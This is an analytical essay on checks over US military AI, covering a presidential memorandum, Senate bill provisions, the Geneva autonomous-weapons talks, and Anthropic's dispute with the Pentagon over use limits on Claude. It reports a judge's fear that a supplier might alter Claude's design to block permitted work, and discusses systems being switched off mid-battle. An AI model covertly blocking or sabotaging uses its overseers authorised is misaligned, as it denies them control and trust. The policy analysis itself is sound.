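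Horowitz also doubts whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out the policy. The privacy group EPIC is harsher. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

Under either reading, the memorandum keeps the checking inside the executive branch. Agencies must report exceptions for suppliers to two of the president's advisers, and must send their testing methods and risk strategy to White House officials for review. The memorandum requires no report to Congress. A classified annex deals with sensitive issues, and under the final section the order creates no right anyone could enforce in court. A president can see almost everything the armed forces do and can stop a strike with one telephone call, which is a powerful check on commanders but does not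 constrain the president's own decisions.

### What the Senate committee proposed

Congress began writing its own rules in the same month. The Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June.

The framework was not yet law in early December. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), its leaders released a compromise text on 8 December, based on the committee's bill and the one the House passed on 22 July. Both chambers still had to approve the text and the president had to sign it. Negotiators can rewrite or drop anything in a committee's draft, so the June provisions show what the committee wanted but may not become law.

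The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as a mixture of restraint and encouragement. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase already in the directive. It makes that phrase more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that they receive enough data to monitor it. The system must also keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. If software mistook a lorry full of refugees for a rocket launcher, investigators could use these records to find out why.

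The draft would also turn the directive's review of new autonomous weapons into law. A defence secretary, who can now rewrite the directive in private, would then need Congress to change the review requirement.

The bill would ban the armed forces from using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. They could still use it to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the armed forces also could not use AI or autonomy to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS points out that the bill does not detail what that judgement would look like. The Pentagon would then decide how much judgement is appropriate, and therefore what the ban forbids.

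The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill shows how hard the gap is to fill. It defines two "levels of human judgment" for weapons by the risk to life if the weapon fails, which is little or none at Level 1 and moderate to high at Level 2. Neither definition specifies what a person must know or do before the weapon fires.

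Level 2 applies to AI software that uses legally protected personal data or whose failure would severely affect its mission. A program that put farmers on a target list would probably qualify, because it would be failing at its mission. Oddly, the definition doesn't mention civilian deaths, even though preventing civilian harm is one of the classification's stated purposes.

The Coons–Reed bill is stricter than the directive in that its reviews would cover AI software as well as weapons. A program that only proposes targets could need approval before development and again before use, and the approval would expire after three years. But the bill is looser about who must approve. The under secretary for research would give the first approval alone and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before giving the second, while the directive requires three senior officials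 each time. The under secretary could also waive an updated legal review, even for more than a year, when a system is going to a real conflict, where mistakes in the review would do the most harm.

One exception would let the defence secretary waive the bill's requirements on human judgement for a weapon that no person continuously monitors, after reviewing the weapon and finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and the exemption would fail if any of them objected within 30 days. In effect, this would write the argument from greater accuracy into law and have Congress judge the evidence. But a committee's veto might not survive in court, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a single chamber of Congress overturn an executive decision.

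### Testing, incident reports and audits

The Senate draft would give much of the work to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, who would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If that cut went through, the law would require far more testing from an office with far fewer people.

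The draft would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses may be the most useful part, because a crew that stops a drone one second before it attacks a bus has found the same fault as a crew that reacts too late, without anyone dying. The House committee wanted a similar programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. NOTUS reports that the Senate version would also make the Pentagon share details of its safety tests with Congress. All of this depends on units noticing and admitting their errors, so it would miss a case where a unit bombs a farmhouse and records a successful strike on a command post.

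Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, find important gaps in the senators' proposals for protecting civilians. An expert named Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal that putting the directive into law is necessary but not sufficient, because without ways to hold people accountable it may preserve only the appearance of human control. That criticism seems right for the provisions on judgement, but it is less fair to those on records and incidents, which would give evidence to whoever investigates a strike.

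Congress has strong powers over the military. It can question officials in secret, demand documents and withhold funding. But its members can stop pressing, as the chairman of the House committee was ready to do after three months of boat strikes. Congress is also slow. The defence bill took six months just to get from the committee's draft to a compromise, and Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be outdated six months after its adoption.

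Congress also has its own auditors, the Government Accountability Office. They can compare what the Pentagon promised with what its offices did, including in classified programmes. An audit in October 2026 examined the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The auditors cannot order anyone to act on their findings, and the Pentagon rejected their recommendation that it measure the effect of its civilian-protection work.

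### The treaty talks in Geneva

American law binds only American forces. A treaty could set the same limits for many countries, and governments have discussed one for 13 years under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has protocols on particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block what all the others want.

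More than 100 countries wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed one, according to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026). The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, was the supporters' chance to start formal negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. On the morning of Saturday 21 November, the delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

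An "instrument" might be a binding protocol or a non-binding declaration. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the existing expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend which it should be. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted an agreement by the end of 2026. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a treaty mandate to American as well as Russian opposition.

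Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons are already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and that each year without rules makes them harder to give up. The United States and Russia have long answered that the law of armed conflict already applies to every weapon, and American diplomats add that autonomy can make attacks more precise. The law does apply, but it leaves open how sure a commander must be before activating a weapon that will choose its own targets, and states have disagreed about that. Both governments are also developing such weapons and have an obvious interest in keeping them.

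Verification is a more serious objection. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software change may let a drone that needed an operator's approval one day fly without it the next. Inspectors would probably learn most from wreckage, as Ukrainian investigators did in Zaporizhzhia, but wreckage can reveal a breach only after an attack.

The countries in favour could negotiate a treaty by themselves, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Nobody could veto the text, but the countries most likely to use the weapons would probably not sign it. Neither Russia nor the United States joined the mine ban, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A treaty without the main military powers might still discourage companies and smaller armies from buying the weapons, but it would do little for soldiers near Bakhmut.

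### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can act much faster than a legislature or a conference. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

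Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended on 2 September.

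Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designations in two courts because they relied on two separate laws. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful, finding that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent work the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract.

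The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work. The appeals court decided that a procurement law allowed the department to exclude this supplier, not whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review. As of mid-October, the exclusion stood.

The limits also had less effect on how the United States was killing people than the publicity suggested. The war against Iran began two days after the refusal, and the armed forces reportedly used Claude in it from the first day. A ban on autonomous warfare might not have forbidden this if people approved the strikes, even if they took only seconds to do so.

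### Who should set the limits

Those who side with the Pentagon argue first that voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs a software company. A chief executive might impose limits that few citizens support, or drop good ones when investors complain. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a brigade using ten products would have to follow ten sets. Soldiers could also die if a company switched off a system during a battle, so a government has good reason to rule that out in advance.

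The case for the supplier is that a maker may decline to sell its product for a use in which the product is unreliable. A company that makes climbing ropes can refuse to supply them for lifting cars, even if that use is legal, because it has seen the ropes break and the buyer may not have. Democratic authority lets officials decide what the armed forces may do, but that does not mean every company must help them. If one refuses, the government can still find another supplier or build its own product.

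The two positions conflict less if refusing a use before the sale is treated separately from interfering afterwards. The buyer can see a limit written into a contract and plan around it, which isn't possible with a hidden switch. The memorandum's text mainly addresses the switch, because it is about the capability to prevent use. But the Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz describes the rule as ending contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. If officials apply it that way, a supplier that is honest about what its product cannot do will risk losing all its government work.

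Models that refuse certain requests fall between the two. The maker trains the refusals in before delivery, like a safety catch, but could change them in any update, which seems close to what Katsas had in mind. It would be reasonable to require the maker to disclose the refusals it knows of and to let the government approve updates. Both requirements would address the fear of sabotage without obliging anyone to sell a model for autonomous killing.

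Anthropic's prohibitions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance also deserve different treatment. A developer knows things about its model's reliability that officials don't, so its warning about autonomous weapons carries some weight, but it has no special knowledge of how much surveillance Americans should accept. Nguyen argues that Congress should set the limits on AI in national security, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. That argument is persuasive for any limit that rests more on values than on engineering.

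A supplier's refusal is a quick safeguard but easy to get around. Anthropic answered Hegseth's demand in two days, and the Pentagon turned to other vendors. The memorandum orders agencies to bring in models from several companies, which makes any one refusal easier to ignore. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing one of the world's leading AI companies, but that loss may not deter a secretary who has a substitute. A supplier may also know very little about how a customer uses its model on a classified network.

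Courts were willing to hear a company's complaint about a contract, but they are much less open to lawsuits on behalf of people whom the armed forces intend to kill. In 2010 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a lawsuit that sought to stop the government from killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen. The judge held that al-Awlaki's father, who had brought the case, had no standing to sue and that much of the case was for the elected branches to decide. An American drone killed al-Awlaki the following year.

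### Outside checks and the school in Minab

No outside body reviews target files the night before an attack, and one that did would in practice become part of the chain of command. The strike on the school in Minab shows where outsiders might still have made a difference.

| Check | What it could have seen | What it could have stopped | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Cuts to civilian-protection staff; rules for checking old files | Money for operations or software | Months |
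| Congress's auditors | A sample of outdated target files | Nothing directly | Months to years |
| Courts | Very little before the strike | Probably nothing | Months to years |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | Very little | Nothing, because people approved the strike | After 2028 |
| A software supplier | Faults in its own product | Use of that product, if it refused beforehand | Days |

The auditors could have done more than this table suggests, because the school's record had been out of date for about ten years, which gave them plenty of time to check the database. If a target database held 10,000 buildings and 2 percent of them had become civilian since their last review, auditors who compared a random 200 with recent images would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. They would probably not find this school, since each building has only a 2 percent chance of being sampled.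 But they would learn that the database was unsafe to rely on, and Congress could withhold money until the Pentagon had checked the rest.
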